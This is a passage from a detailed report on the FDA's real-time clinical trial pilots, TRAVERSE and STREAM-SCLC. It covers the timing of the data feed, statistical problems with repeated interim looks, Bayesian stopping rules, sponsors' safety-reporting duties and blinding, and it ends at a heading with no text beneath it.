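The real-time feed started too late to catch tumour lysis in TRAVERSE. The last patients joined in July 2024. Unless they had long interruptions, they finished building up their venetoclax dose by about early October 2024 and completed all 13 cycles around the end of July 2025. Accounts of when Paradigm's feed began range from December 2025 to April 2026. By then, the patients still in the trial should have stopped both venetoclax and rituximab. They had also passed the point at which AstraZeneca measured the primary endpoint, so the FDA could not have received those results in real time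 either. The agency's announcement did not mention this.

The feed could still report later events. Patients who continue acalabrutinib remain at risk of infection, bleeding and irregular heart rhythms. Infection is a particular concern because five of the 21 patients in the earlier trial died of Covid-19, all of them unvaccinated. The feed could also report relapses among patients who had stopped treatment. By mid-2025 at least 73 patients had responded well enough to enter the randomised part, and early reports of relapses would help show whether stopping is safe. But comparing the two groups after every relapse would raise the risk of a false conclusion.

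Paradigm's Kent Thoelke said the signals covered eligibility, but in TRAVERSE, eligibility signals could only concern patients whom doctors had already admitted in 2024. Thoelke may have been thinking of Amgen's trial, or Paradigm may have tested its software on old records.

### STREAM-SCLC

Small cell lung cancer grows and spreads quickly. In the limited stage, the cancer is in one lung and possibly nearby lymph nodes (HEAL Collaborative, 2024), and doctors commonly treat it with chemotherapy and radiation at the same time. In the extensive stage, it has spread further.

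The FDA's announcement did not name the drug in Amgen's trial. Pharmacally's *FDA Real-Time Trials* (2026) identifies it as tarlatamab, which Amgen sells as Imdelltra. This is probably right, because tarlatamab is Amgen's established drug for small cell lung cancer and the company is already testing it for limited-stage disease. But the registry number Pharmacally gives, NCT05361395, belongs to a different trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *First-Line Tarlatamab in Combination With Carboplatin, Etoposide, and PD-L1 Inhibitor* lists that number for a study of 184 patients with extensive-stage disease, so that study's details cannot fill the gaps in the table above.

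STREAM-SCLC appears to have no public registry entry under its own name. US law does not require sponsors to register Phase 1 drug trials, so this is not necessarily a sign of secrecy. Without one, however, outsiders cannot check how many patients Amgen plans to enrol, what the trial will measure or whether all patients will receive the same treatment.

According to Amgen, one end of tarlatamab attaches to DLL3, a protein on the tumour cells, and the other to CD3 on T cells, a type of immune cell. This brings the two cells together and activates the T cell to kill the tumour cell. In November 2025 the FDA gave tarlatamab full approval for extensive-stage disease that had progressed during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. In the supporting trial, patients on tarlatamab had a 40% lower risk of death than those on chemotherapy, Amgen (2025) reported. Fierce Pharma's *ASCO* (2025) adds that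 patients tolerated tarlatamab better than chemotherapy.

Tarlatamab's best-known danger, cytokine release syndrome, comes from the same mechanism. Activated T cells release cytokines, the chemical messengers of the immune system, and too many at once cause the syndrome. It typically follows one of the first doses, often within a day or so, and usually starts with a fever. Most cases are mild, but blood pressure and oxygen levels can fall dangerously. Tarlatamab can also affect the nervous system, causing confusion, difficulty speaking or, more rarely, seizures.

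Cytokine release should be easier for software to detect than the neurological effects. Doctors grade its severity largely by the patient's temperature, need for low blood pressure treatment, and oxygen requirements, most of which are recorded in structured fields. Confusion is more likely to appear in a nurse's note, perhaps only as a remark that the patient could not name the month. A fever still needs interpretation, because patients with lung cancer can also get one from pneumonia.

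Mild reactions are common, so if every fever after a first dose counted as a signal, reviewers would receive many reports of something they already expected. Amgen and the FDA could instead set the threshold at severe cases, to detect individual emergencies, or at a reaction rate higher than in earlier trials, to show that a dose or combination was more dangerous than expected. They have not published their criteria, so it is unclear whether they chose either.

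A fast feed would be most useful for tarlatamab during the early doses, when the risk of cytokine release is highest. In April 2026, however, Amgen was still selecting sites for STREAM-SCLC, so the trial had apparently not reached that period. TRAVERSE had already passed its period of highest risk for tumour lysis. The FDA had therefore shown that it could receive signals, but had not yet tested the feed on either of these acute reactions, which are the strongest reasons for using it.

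### What "validated" means

The FDA's only reported result in April was that it had "received and validated" signals from TRAVERSE. In software engineering, validating a system usually means showing that it does what its users need. Paradigm Health (2026) describes working with the agency on "reporting and validation protocols" and on making their software compatible. This fits a technical check of this kind better than a comparison with patients' charts.

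Drug researchers also use "validated" to describe a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicts a benefit patients would notice, such as a longer life. The FDA did not claim that the signals were validated in this sense. Their validation also does not show that the three drugs in TRAVERSE are safe or effective.

Neither Paradigm nor the FDA has disclosed how many signals the agency received or how many patients they came from. If all 29 sites had enrolled equal numbers, MD Anderson and the University of Pennsylvania would have had about seven patients combined, and the five US sites about 19 combined. The actual numbers will differ, but the first test may well have involved very few people.

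A few signals are enough to show that a connection works, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails. Suppose the hospitals had recorded ten serious events and the software had reported all ten. Software that misses a quarter of such events would still report all ten about once in 18 attempts (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

TRAVERSE could provide a better test without any new serious events. AstraZeneca already has a conventional record of those that occurred during the first year of treatment. With the hospitals' cooperation, Paradigm could run its software on the charts from that year and count how many of those events the software would have reported. Neither Paradigm nor AstraZeneca has reported such a test.

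The MRD result needed for the primary endpoint might never enter the hospital record. A central laboratory performs the test, and central laboratories often send trial results directly to the sponsor. If that happened in TRAVERSE, software connected only to the hospital would miss half of what the endpoint requires. Paradigm says it also draws on other sources but has not said whether they include this laboratory.

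### What has happened since April 2026

On 12 May, Paradigm Health announced that its model was "already operational" in both trials. Two weeks earlier, the FDA had said that Amgen was still selecting sites. Both statements could be true if Paradigm had the software ready for STREAM-SCLC before any patient joined, or if Amgen opened its first site between the two announcements.

By early December 2026, the companies and the FDA appeared to have published no enrolment figure for STREAM-SCLC, no count of signals from either trial and no comparison between the signals and the conventional data. The public evidence for the feed was therefore much the same as in April.

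In October, Amgen announced results for tarlatamab from a different trial. According to Amgen's *IMDELLTRA® IN COMBINATION WITH IMFINZI® REDUCED RISK OF DEATH* (2026), interim Phase 3 data showed a 58% lower risk of death when patients with extensive-stage disease received tarlatamab with Imfinzi as part of their first treatment. Imfinzi is a drug from AstraZeneca, the other company in the FDA's project.

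### What Amgen wants to learn

In April, Amgen's Paul Burton said the programme could be "transformational on so many levels", a remark HHS included in its collection of reactions. By June, he was describing a narrower aim, telling Schell that Amgen wanted to learn whether "a more embedded, routine-care-based trial model can work credibly" and reduce the burden on patients and sites without losing rigour.

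A trial based on routine care relies as far as possible on the visits, tests and notes that are already part of patients' ordinary treatment. Amgen could do this even if the FDA never looked at a signal before the trial ended, so it is a separate goal from sending the agency data sooner.

To find out, Amgen would have to measure staff hours, additional visits and missing data, and preferably compare them with those in a similar trial run in the usual way. While the routine submissions continue, Amgen can only estimate what sites would save by dropping the old procedures.

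If Amgen chooses only major cancer centres as trial sites, it will learn little about whether the model works where most people receive routine care. These centres already have research staff and experience with drugs like tarlatamab, but many community hospitals have neither, and patients starting tarlatamab need close observation after the first doses. Including smaller hospitals would make the trial more informative for Burton's purpose, but probably slower to set up.

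### What the two trials cannot show

Both trials are too small to reveal much about rare harms. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 108 patients has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. Getting the data faster would reveal that case sooner but would not raise the chance of seeing it. Large trials also involve many more hospitals and record systems, and a procedure that engineers can supervise by hand at a few sites may be much harder to maintain at 200.

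TRAVERSE also avoids the complications of blinding, which might arise in another tarlatamab trial, DeLLphi-306. *Study Evaluating Tarlatamab After Chemoradiotherapy in Limited-Stage Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (2023) describes DeLLphi-306 as a blinded, placebo-controlled Phase 3 trial in limited-stage disease with a planned enrolment of 400. A signal reporting cytokine release soon after the first dose would strongly suggest that the patient had received tarlatamab, even if the signal did not include the treatment group. Paradigm's platform sends signals to the sponsor and the FDA together, so a blinded trial would probably need a different route for some of them.

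DeLLphi-306 also measures efficacy in a way that would be hard to reproduce from a hospital feed. One of its main outcomes is how long patients live without their cancer growing. Independent reviewers judge this from scans without knowing which treatment each patient received, according to Montefiore Einstein's *Study Evaluating Tarlatamab After Chemoradiotherapy in Limited-Stage Small-Cell Lung Cancer*. A local radiologist's report might reach the FDA sooner, but it could differ from the reviewers' later judgement, which the trial uses for this outcome.

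Cancer is in some ways an unusually favourable setting for real-time trials, because patients visit the hospital often and their doctors order regular blood tests and scans whether or not they are in a trial. In a depression trial, the primary endpoint may be a questionnaire that clinicians rarely use in ordinary care. In a heart disease trial, a participant may feel well for three years and then have a heart attack in another city. Many Phase 1 trials outside cancer enrol healthy volunteers in specialist units, where there may be no hospital record for the software to read.

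The three drugs in TRAVERSE are also familiar. Doctors had used them for years before the FDA and AstraZeneca agreed on what to report, so both sides knew which reactions to look for. If STREAM-SCLC does use tarlatamab, the same is largely true of Amgen's trial. When nobody has taken a compound before, the sponsor can base its list of signals only on laboratory and animal studies, and the list may omit reactions that those studies did not predict.

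## What repeated looks at the data do to conclusions

Even an accurate signal can mislead, because in a small group of patients chance can make a useless drug look effective or a tolerable one look dangerous. A false positive is a conclusion that a drug works when it does not, and a false negative is a failure to detect a real benefit.

Researchers usually guard against false positives with a significance test. They calculate the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the drug had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%. A drug with no effect therefore produces a significant result in one test out of twenty, on average. Half of those results favour the drug and half count against it, so the chance of wrongly declaring it better is 2.5%, the limit the FDA normally applies. Sponsors limit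 false negatives mainly by enrolling more patients, usually enough for an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the benefit they expect.

### Why more looks produce more false positives

The 5% false-positive rate assumes that the sponsor tests the data once, at a planned end. Suppose the sponsor instead tests the data each time results come in from another fifth of the patients, and stops at the first significant result. A useless drug then has five chances to look effective by chance, and stopping early keeps out the later patients whose results would have cancelled out the luck.

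In 1969 the statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how much repeated looks at accumulating data raise the false-positive rate. It rises from 5% to about 14% with five equally spaced looks, and to 19% with ten. Separate tests on new patients would produce higher rates, 23% and 40%, but each repeated look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree. McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. The note also showed that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each one brings the overall rate back to 5%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

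In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. About 40% of the way through, 45 of 143 patients in one group had done well, compared with 29 of 143 in the other. This difference was significant (p = 0.042), though it had not been with one fewer patient per group. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but it was no longer significant because the groups were much larger (p = 0.212).

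Repeated looks at the data raise the false-positive rate when someone is prepared to stop the trial or declare success whenever a good result appears. If the FDA watched a feed every day but judged the drug only on the planned final test, the rate would stay at 5%, provided nobody changed the trial because of what the agency had seen.

### Stricter thresholds at each look

Sponsors who want the option to stop a trial early set a stricter threshold for each look in advance. Statisticians call this a group sequential design because they analyse the data after each successive group of patients. The z-score at look k, written z_k, is the observed difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance. In a single two-sided test at the 5% level, a result is statistically significant if the z-score is at least 1.96 in either direction.

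Stuart Pocock proposed the same threshold at every look: stop if |z_k| ≥ c. For five looks c is 2.41, equivalent to a p-value of 1.58%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls: stop if |z_k| ≥ c√(K/k), where K is the total number of looks. For five looks this c is about 2.04, so the z-score has to reach 4.56 at the first look but only 2.04 at the last. A third rule, Haybittle-Peto, requires a p-value below 0.1% at every interim look and leaves the final test at 5%. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares the p-values that each rule requires:

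| Look | Share of data | Unadjusted | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1.58% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 1.58% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 5% | 1.58% | 0.85% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 5% | 1.58% | 2.28% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 1.58% | 4.17% | 5% |
| Overall false-positive rate | | 14% | 5% | 5% | about 5% |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end with a p-value of 3% has failed, which many doctors find hard to accept. In the chapter's example with three looks, a Pocock trial that runs to the end also needs 15% more patients than a trial with a single test, compared with less than 2% more under O'Brien-Fleming. If the drug works as well as expected, however, the Pocock trial is smaller on average because it often stops sooner. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential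 designs* (2025) describes O'Brien-Fleming thresholds as the most common choice for a single endpoint. Sponsors know less about a drug's risks early on, so they want an early stop to require a very large benefit.

These rules assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that restriction in 1983 with alpha spending, which treats the 5% (alpha, or α) as a budget. A function α(t) states how much of it the sponsor may have spent once a fraction t of the planned data is in. It starts at zero and reaches the full 5% at the end, and each look can use whatever has become available since the previous one. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) gives the two usual functions for a two-sided test:

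- Pocock type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 4 − 4Φ(q/√t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and q is the value at which Φ equals 1 − α/4. When α is 5%, q is 2.24. Halfway through a trial, the Pocock type has released 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the O'Brien-Fleming type only 0.3.

Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of clot removal for stroke that used this method. The investigators planned to enroll 690 patients and take three interim looks at the data. At the first look, with 174 patients followed up, the p-value was 0.004, below the stopping threshold of 0.0125, so they stopped the trial. The final analysis of all 221 patients who had enrolled by then gave almost the same estimate of benefit.

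Alpha spending lets a sponsor change the dates of its looks at the data, but not because of what the results show. It would therefore suit a live feed less well than its flexibility suggests. A signal reaches the FDA because something has happened to a patient, so if a reviewer ran a test whenever signals came in, the dates of the tests would depend on the results.

A newer method, the e-value, lets a sponsor check the data as often as it likes. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies the method to trial monitoring. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, patient by patient, that the drug works. If the drug is useless and the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler ever holds $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. A sponsor can therefore stop the trial whenever the e-value reaches 20. However, such a trial usually needs more patients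 to detect a real benefit than one with a few planned looks.

None of these thresholds corrects the estimate of how well the drug works. A trial is more likely to stop early when chance has made the drug look better than it is, so the results at that point tend to overstate the benefit. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, with ten looks and Pocock's thresholds, the true benefit was 0.35 standard deviations, but the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. Statisticians have ways to correct for this, but according to the chapter, trials rarely use them.

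### Bayesian monitoring

A Bayesian analysis calculates the probability that the drug works, given the data so far. It starts from a prior, which represents researchers' beliefs before the trial, and updates it with the results. A typical monitoring rule stops the trial when the probability of a benefit exceeds 95%.

Some Bayesians argue that such a rule needs no adjustment for repeated looks. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) illustrates this with two investigators who have identical results from 200 patients. One planned to stop there and can declare the drug effective. The other planned to add 200 patients if the first results fell short, so under Pocock's rule the same data are not significant. It seems odd that an investigator's private plan should change what the data mean.

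But the unadjusted rule does produce more false positives as the number of looks grows. In an example with up to 1,000 patients, Zhou and Ji found that a useless drug would win approval under a 95% rule 5% of the time with one look, 13% with five and 17% with ten. The rate rose to 30% with 100 looks and 39% with a look after every patient. These last two cases are the closest to what a real-time feed would make possible.

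The two sides are partly answering different questions. An investigator may want to know what can be learned about one drug from one trial, whereas a regulator applies the same rule to hundreds of drugs, so the overall error rate matters. Zhou and Ji accept that a regulator can reasonably take that rate into account, and the adjustment is simple. With five looks, raising the required probability from 95% to 98.3% brought the false-positive rate back to 5%, with thresholds nearly identical to Pocock's. A sceptical prior, under which any effect was probably tiny, produced thresholds between Pocock's and O'Brien-Fleming's. Pfizer and BioNTech used a Bayesian design with four planned interim looks in their Covid-19 vaccine trial, and set its thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate at 2.5%.

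In January 2026 the FDA issued a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, that allows for both views. A trial succeeds if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. The sponsor can choose c to limit false positives in the conventional way. If the FDA agrees, the sponsor can instead interpret the probability directly, so that 98% means a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective, but this interpretation is only as reliable as the prior. In either case the FDA wants a criterion for every interim decision. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) takes the guidance to mean that sponsors have to justify their criteria and priors and work out in advance how the design will perform.

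### Small trials without a comparison group

In many early-phase trials, every patient receives the drug and researchers count reactions and responses. TRAVERSE worked this way for its first year. With few patients and no comparison group, wide swings in the estimates are a more immediate problem than the number of tests.

Suppose a drug causes serious toxicity in 20% of patients. The chance that exactly two of the first three patients are affected is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, and the chance that all three are is 0.2³ = 0.8%. So 10.4% of the time, the drug appears more than three times as toxic as it is. About half the time (0.8³ = 51%), none of the three is affected and the drug appears safe. The typical error in the estimated rate is 23 percentage points with three patients, 7 with 30 and about 4 with 108, the number in TRAVERSE.

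The problem grows for a regulator that watches many trials. If the FDA followed ten such drugs, the chance that at least one would show two or more reactions in its first three patients would be 67%. That drug's early data would look alarming even though its risk was ordinary.

A stopping rule sets, before the trial, how much bad luck the sponsor will tolerate. One widely used rule is part of the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which the FDA has designated fit for purpose in Phase 1 cancer trials. The rule starts by treating every toxicity rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If doctors will accept a rate of up to 30%, the researchers calculate the probability that the true rate is above 30% after each group of three patients, and they abandon the dose if that probability exceeds 95%. After two toxic reactions in three patients, the probability is 92%, so they don't abandon the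 dose, though in a BOIN trial with several doses they would give the next patients a lower one. After three reactions in three patients, the probability is 99%, so they abandon the dose.

The sponsor can turn the rule into a table before treating anyone. The table below covers up to 15 patients on a single dose, and its second version uses a more cautious cut-off of 90%.

| Patients treated | Stop at this many reactions (95% rule) | Stop at this many reactions (90% rule) |
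|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Chance of stopping if the true rate is 20% | 3% | 12% |
| Chance of stopping if the true rate is 50% | 63% | 80% |

The 95% rule rarely stops an acceptable drug, but it misses more than a third of the drugs that harm half the patients. The 90% rule catches more of these harmful drugs but wrongly stops four times as many acceptable ones. Reducing both errors at once would require more patients. Because the rule is set in advance, the sponsor has to choose between the two errors calmly, before anyone has seen two patients in intensive care.

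With so few patients, the result also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the researchers had started from a more optimistic prior, equivalent to three earlier patients who took the drug without a serious reaction. After two reactions in the next three patients, the probability that the rate exceeds 30% would be 65% instead of 92%. The FDA warns in its Bayesian draft that a trial's performance is more sensitive to the prior when the sample is small or an interim look comes early.

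Faster reporting would keep the count of reactions up to date, but it could also bias the estimated risk. If the rule covers reactions within 28 days, a patient who reacts on day 3 counts at once, while one who stays well counts as unaffected only on day 28. A reviewer who divides reactions by the number of patients whose outcomes are known will therefore overestimate the risk. Researchers can avoid this by waiting until the whole group has finished the 28 days, or by including the time that patients have already spent free of reactions in the calculation.

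### Watching for harm and judging benefit

Ciolino and colleagues recommend safety monitoring in every trial, whatever its phase, but early looks for benefit only in large, late-phase trials. Errors about harm and benefit have different consequences. A false alarm about harm may lead researchers to pause enrolment for a few weeks and examine the cases, though it could also lead them to abandon a good drug. If they miss a real harm, the next patients suffer it. A false conclusion of benefit can lead to thousands of people taking a useless drug, and if the trial stops early, there may be no further patients whose results could correct the mistake.

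The EARLY trial tested atabecestat, an experimental drug for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers had planned no early test for benefit, but they ended the trial after enrolling 557 of the intended 1,650 participants because the drug was causing serious rises in liver enzymes. They later confirmed that it had also worsened participants' thinking. Waiting for the planned end would have exposed hundreds more people to the drug.

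Chance can also mislead reviewers who monitor safety, because they follow many side effects at once. If a trial tracks 20 unrelated side effects and each has a 5% chance of looking worrying by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. It is therefore better to treat a safety signal as a reason to investigate than as a finding. In a trial without a comparison group, investigators have to compare the signal with rates from earlier patients, who may have been sicker or had different care.

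Stopping a trial because a drug seems not to work can produce a false negative but not a false positive. In SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke, researchers stopped for this reason after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, when 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group had recovered well.

Valid stopping thresholds control the risk of a false positive, but a regulator may still want data from more patients before it trusts a trial that stopped early for benefit. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, gives a cautionary example in sabizabulin, a drug for patients in hospital with Covid-19. Its sponsor had planned an interim look at the first 150 patients, with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, and stopped the trial early for benefit, but the FDA declined to authorise the drug.

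### Could FDA reviewers run unplanned analyses?

Mark Tobolowsky and James Valentine, the lawyers who questioned the use of raw data, also see a statistical risk. Before a trial ends, the sponsor writes a statistical analysis plan that fixes which tests it will run. The lawyers point out that FDA staff often run their own analyses of completed studies, using whatever methods they consider appropriate. The lawyers ask what would stop reviewers from doing the same during a trial.

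After a trial, such analyses are useful, and reviewers often use them to test a sponsor's more optimistic claims. By then, they cannot change what happened to the patients. During a trial, a worrying result could lead the FDA to halt it, and a run of good results due to chance could lead the sponsor to enrol different patients or move to the next phase. Tobolowsky and Valentine raise the risk of both false positives and false negatives.

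The FDA answers that reviewers see only the signals agreed in advance, which does restrict them. A reviewer who is told that a tumour has shrunk, but not the patient's age, sex or previous treatment, cannot search through subgroups until one looks impressive. The reviewer also cannot switch to a more flattering endpoint without the data for it.

An agreement on what data to send does not settle how often reviewers may test the data, what threshold they will use or what they may do about the result. Even if reviewers test only one agreed endpoint, testing it at the 5% significance level after each of ten updates gives a false-positive rate of 19%. These details matter more because Makary has suggested that the agency might eventually make regulatory decisions before a trial finishes.

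The FDA already asks sponsors for this information. Adaptive designs allow planned changes to a trial in response to interim data, and the FDA's final guidance on them replaced a 2010 version in late 2019, as Mezher (2019) reported in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive Trial Designs*. A newer international draft, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), would have sponsors specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the statistical methods and the expected rule for each decision before the trial starts. It also recommends a detailed record of who saw which interim data. The FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026. The E20 draft is mainly about large confirmatory trials but describes its principles as relevant to every phase.

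The FDA has not published an equivalent plan for its own reviewers in TRAVERSE or STREAM-SCLC. It should not ban unplanned analyses completely, because nobody can list every harm in advance, and a reviewer who notices an unexpected pattern of liver failure should pursue it. The agency could be much stricter about efficacy and limit its tests to a few dates and thresholds agreed with the sponsor.

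In TRAVERSE, repeated looks at the data matter most for the randomised comparison between continuing acalabrutinib and stopping it. The trial is not blinded, so anyone who receives every relapse report along with the patient's treatment could compare the two groups as results come in. The E20 draft strongly recommends that sponsors and investigators not see accumulating results by treatment group, even in trials without blinding. Neither the FDA nor AstraZeneca has disclosed whether the feed identifies each patient's treatment group.

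## Who acts when a safety signal appears

In a conventional trial, a hospital that sees a serious side effect tells the sponsor, and the sponsor decides whether it must report the event to the FDA within days. In the two proof-of-concept trials, software also sends some of these events to the sponsor and the FDA at the same time. The existing duties still apply, because as of May 2026 the FDA had proposed no binding requirements for real-time trials, according to Hall Render's *FDA Moves Toward Real-Time Clinical Trial Modernization* (2026).

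### Present duties and deadlines

| Who acts | Whom they tell | What prompts it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Sponsor | Any serious adverse event, whatever its cause | Immediately |
| Investigator | Ethics board | An unanticipated problem that puts participants at risk | Promptly |
| Sponsor | FDA | An unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused | 7 calendar days after first receiving the information |
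| Sponsor | FDA and all investigators using the drug | Any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or other evidence of a significant risk | 15 calendar days after deciding that it qualifies |
| DMC | Sponsor | Results suggesting that the trial should change or stop | Set by the committee's charter |
| FDA | Sponsor, through a clinical hold | An unreasonable and significant risk to participants, among other grounds | None |

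Investigators report the most. They must report serious events, such as deaths, hospital admissions and lasting disabilities, even if the drug doesn't seem to have caused them. *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the FDA repeated this duty in guidance it finalised in December 2025.

The sponsor then filters these reports. Under 21 CFR 312.32 (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*), a single event needs an expedited report only if it is serious and unexpected and there is evidence that the drug caused it. An event is unexpected if the investigator brochure, which tells doctors what is known about the drug, omits it or describes only a milder or less specific reaction. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

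The evidence needed depends on the event. One case of liver injury can be enough, because it is uncommon and often caused by drugs. If the disease itself often causes the event, the sponsor has to show that it happens more often in treated patients than in a comparison group.

The seven-day deadline starts when the sponsor first receives the information, while the 15-day deadline starts when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies for reporting. A sponsor that spends three weeks investigating a non-fatal reaction under the 15-day deadline can therefore still report it on time, although the regulation also requires it to investigate promptly. *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports*, a summary on FDA's website, counts both deadlines from first receipt, but the regulation is binding.

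A data monitoring committee (DMC) only advises the sponsor, as Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains, so it can't stop a trial itself. The sponsor, not the committee, is responsible for reporting to the FDA. The agency's 2024 draft guidance, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, accepts that a committee's threshold for recommending a major change "may be higher" than the threshold for a safety report. A sponsor may therefore have to report a risk that its DMC considers tolerable.

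The ethics board, formally an institutional review board (IRB), approves the trial and its consent form before it starts and can suspend its approval if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The US National Institutes of Health, in its *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB*, tells its own investigators to send the board every expedited report they receive.

A clinical hold is the FDA's strongest tool during a trial. Under a full hold, the sponsor can't give the drug to new participants and must take current participants off it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A partial hold might stop only the highest dose. The agency normally tries to discuss the problem with the sponsor first, but it can skip this if participants are in immediate and serious danger. It can impose a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. The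 sponsor can't resume until the agency agrees.

### One event by both routes

Suppose a patient in an open-label cancer trial goes into intensive care on a Monday with liver failure. The investigator's brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, so the failure is unexpected as well as life-threatening.

On the conventional route, the investigator hears about the patient on Tuesday and calls the sponsor that day. A physician at the sponsor asks for a viral hepatitis test and a list of the patient's other medicines. By Friday the test is negative and the physician concludes that the drug may be responsible. The sponsor has until the following Tuesday, seven days after the call, to tell the FDA, and 15 days from Friday to send a report to every investigator using the drug. The investigator also informs the ethics board. If the trial has a DMC, its members may hold an extra meeting.

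With a real-time feed, the investigator still calls the sponsor on Tuesday. Liver tests are structured data, so a signal could reach the sponsor and the FDA on Wednesday, given the median transfer time of 1.7 days reported for Paradigm's platform. The sponsor would already know from the call, but the FDA would learn up to six days earlier than it otherwise might. The signal would include the blood results but not the hepatitis test result or a doctor's opinion on the cause, so the agency would know that something serious had happened but have little basis for a decision about the drug.

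Who learns of a signal first depends on where the patient is treated and when the signal arrives. If another ward admits the patient and nobody tells the investigator until Thursday, the sponsor and the FDA learn of the signal from the software before the investigator does. If the signal arrives on a Saturday, the sponsor or the FDA learns first, depending on which has someone on duty. If the patient goes to a hospital that isn't connected to Paradigm, the FDA learns from the sponsor, as before. This could be common in TRAVERSE, because 24 of its 29 sites are outside the United States and the FDA named only two participating hospitals, both American.

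Automatic delivery also makes it legally unclear when the seven-day clock starts. The regulation starts it at the sponsor's "initial receipt of the information" and does not mention software. If a signal arrives on Saturday and no one reads it until Monday, two of the seven days may already count as used. A cautious sponsor would assume they do and pay someone to monitor the feed at weekends.

The FDA could let the feed replace some expedited reports without changing the regulation, which, as published in the eCFR, allows the head of the responsible review division to agree in advance to a different reporting format or frequency. The agency has not announced such an agreement for either trial.

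### What the FDA would learn that it does not learn now

The feed would add more for reactions that doctors already expect. Cytokine release syndrome is a known effect of tarlatamab, so a patient hospitalized with it has had a serious reaction, but usually an expected one that does not require an expedited report from the sponsor. The sponsor must report a clinically important rise in the rate of such reactions, but only after someone at the company notices the rise and judges it important. A reviewer who received each case could notice the rise independently.

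The FDA can also compare drugs from rival companies. If two sponsors are testing similar drugs and each sees one unusual case of heart inflammation, neither knows about the other's patient, but the agency might connect the two cases within days.

Janet Woodcock, a former acting FDA commissioner who spent more than 30 years at the agency, doubts that real-time trials are worth the effort. She told Potter that they would be "an extremely modest tool only for use in special circumstances". She said that many thousands of trials are under way and the FDA has only hundreds of reviewers. Investigators, sponsors and data monitoring committees already watch for harm.

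Woodcock's objection is persuasive for cases like the liver failure, where the doctor treats the patient and the sponsor hears by telephone regardless of what the FDA does. It is weaker when the warning is a pattern across companies, which no existing group outside the FDA can see. But a reviewer needs time to look for the pattern, and two trials are a poor test of whether the agency could do this for 2,000. In its request for information, the FDA asked how to measure "the detection and response time for safety signals". Response time depends on staffing, and the agency has published no target for it.

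### When the FDA knows something the sponsor must not

Tobolowsky and Valentine ask how the FDA could discuss a signal with a sponsor that must stay blinded. Suppose reviewers see three cases of liver injury, all in patients on the drug, and ask the sponsor to test all patients' livers more often. The sponsor could guess from the request what they have seen. If the reviewers stay silent to keep the sponsor blinded, more patients may be harmed.

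The FDA could avoid this by staying blinded too, but Woodcock told Potter that reviewers of a blinded trial lack the context to make sense of individual adverse events.

The simplest solution is to use the feed only in open-label trials, which have no blind to protect. TRAVERSE is open-label, as are many early cancer trials. Amgen has not published the design of STREAM-SCLC. In a blinded trial, the sponsor could set up a small safety group that sees the treatment assignments but does not help run the trial, and the FDA would talk only to that group. Sponsors already use similar arrangements for ordinary safety reporting. The December 2025 guidance gives sponsors more freedom to choose who reviews pooled safety data and reduces the need for unblinding, Eglovitch reported. The FDA has not said whether it would require a separate group for real-time signals.

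Tobolowsky and Valentine also ask what happens to the sponsor's obligations if the FDA is "better informed than the sponsor". In the two current trials, Paradigm should prevent that, at least for the signals themselves, by sending them to the FDA and the sponsor at the same time. But if hospitals or contractors sent data straight to the agency, a company could be legally responsible for a danger it did not yet know about.

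### If the DMC and the FDA disagree

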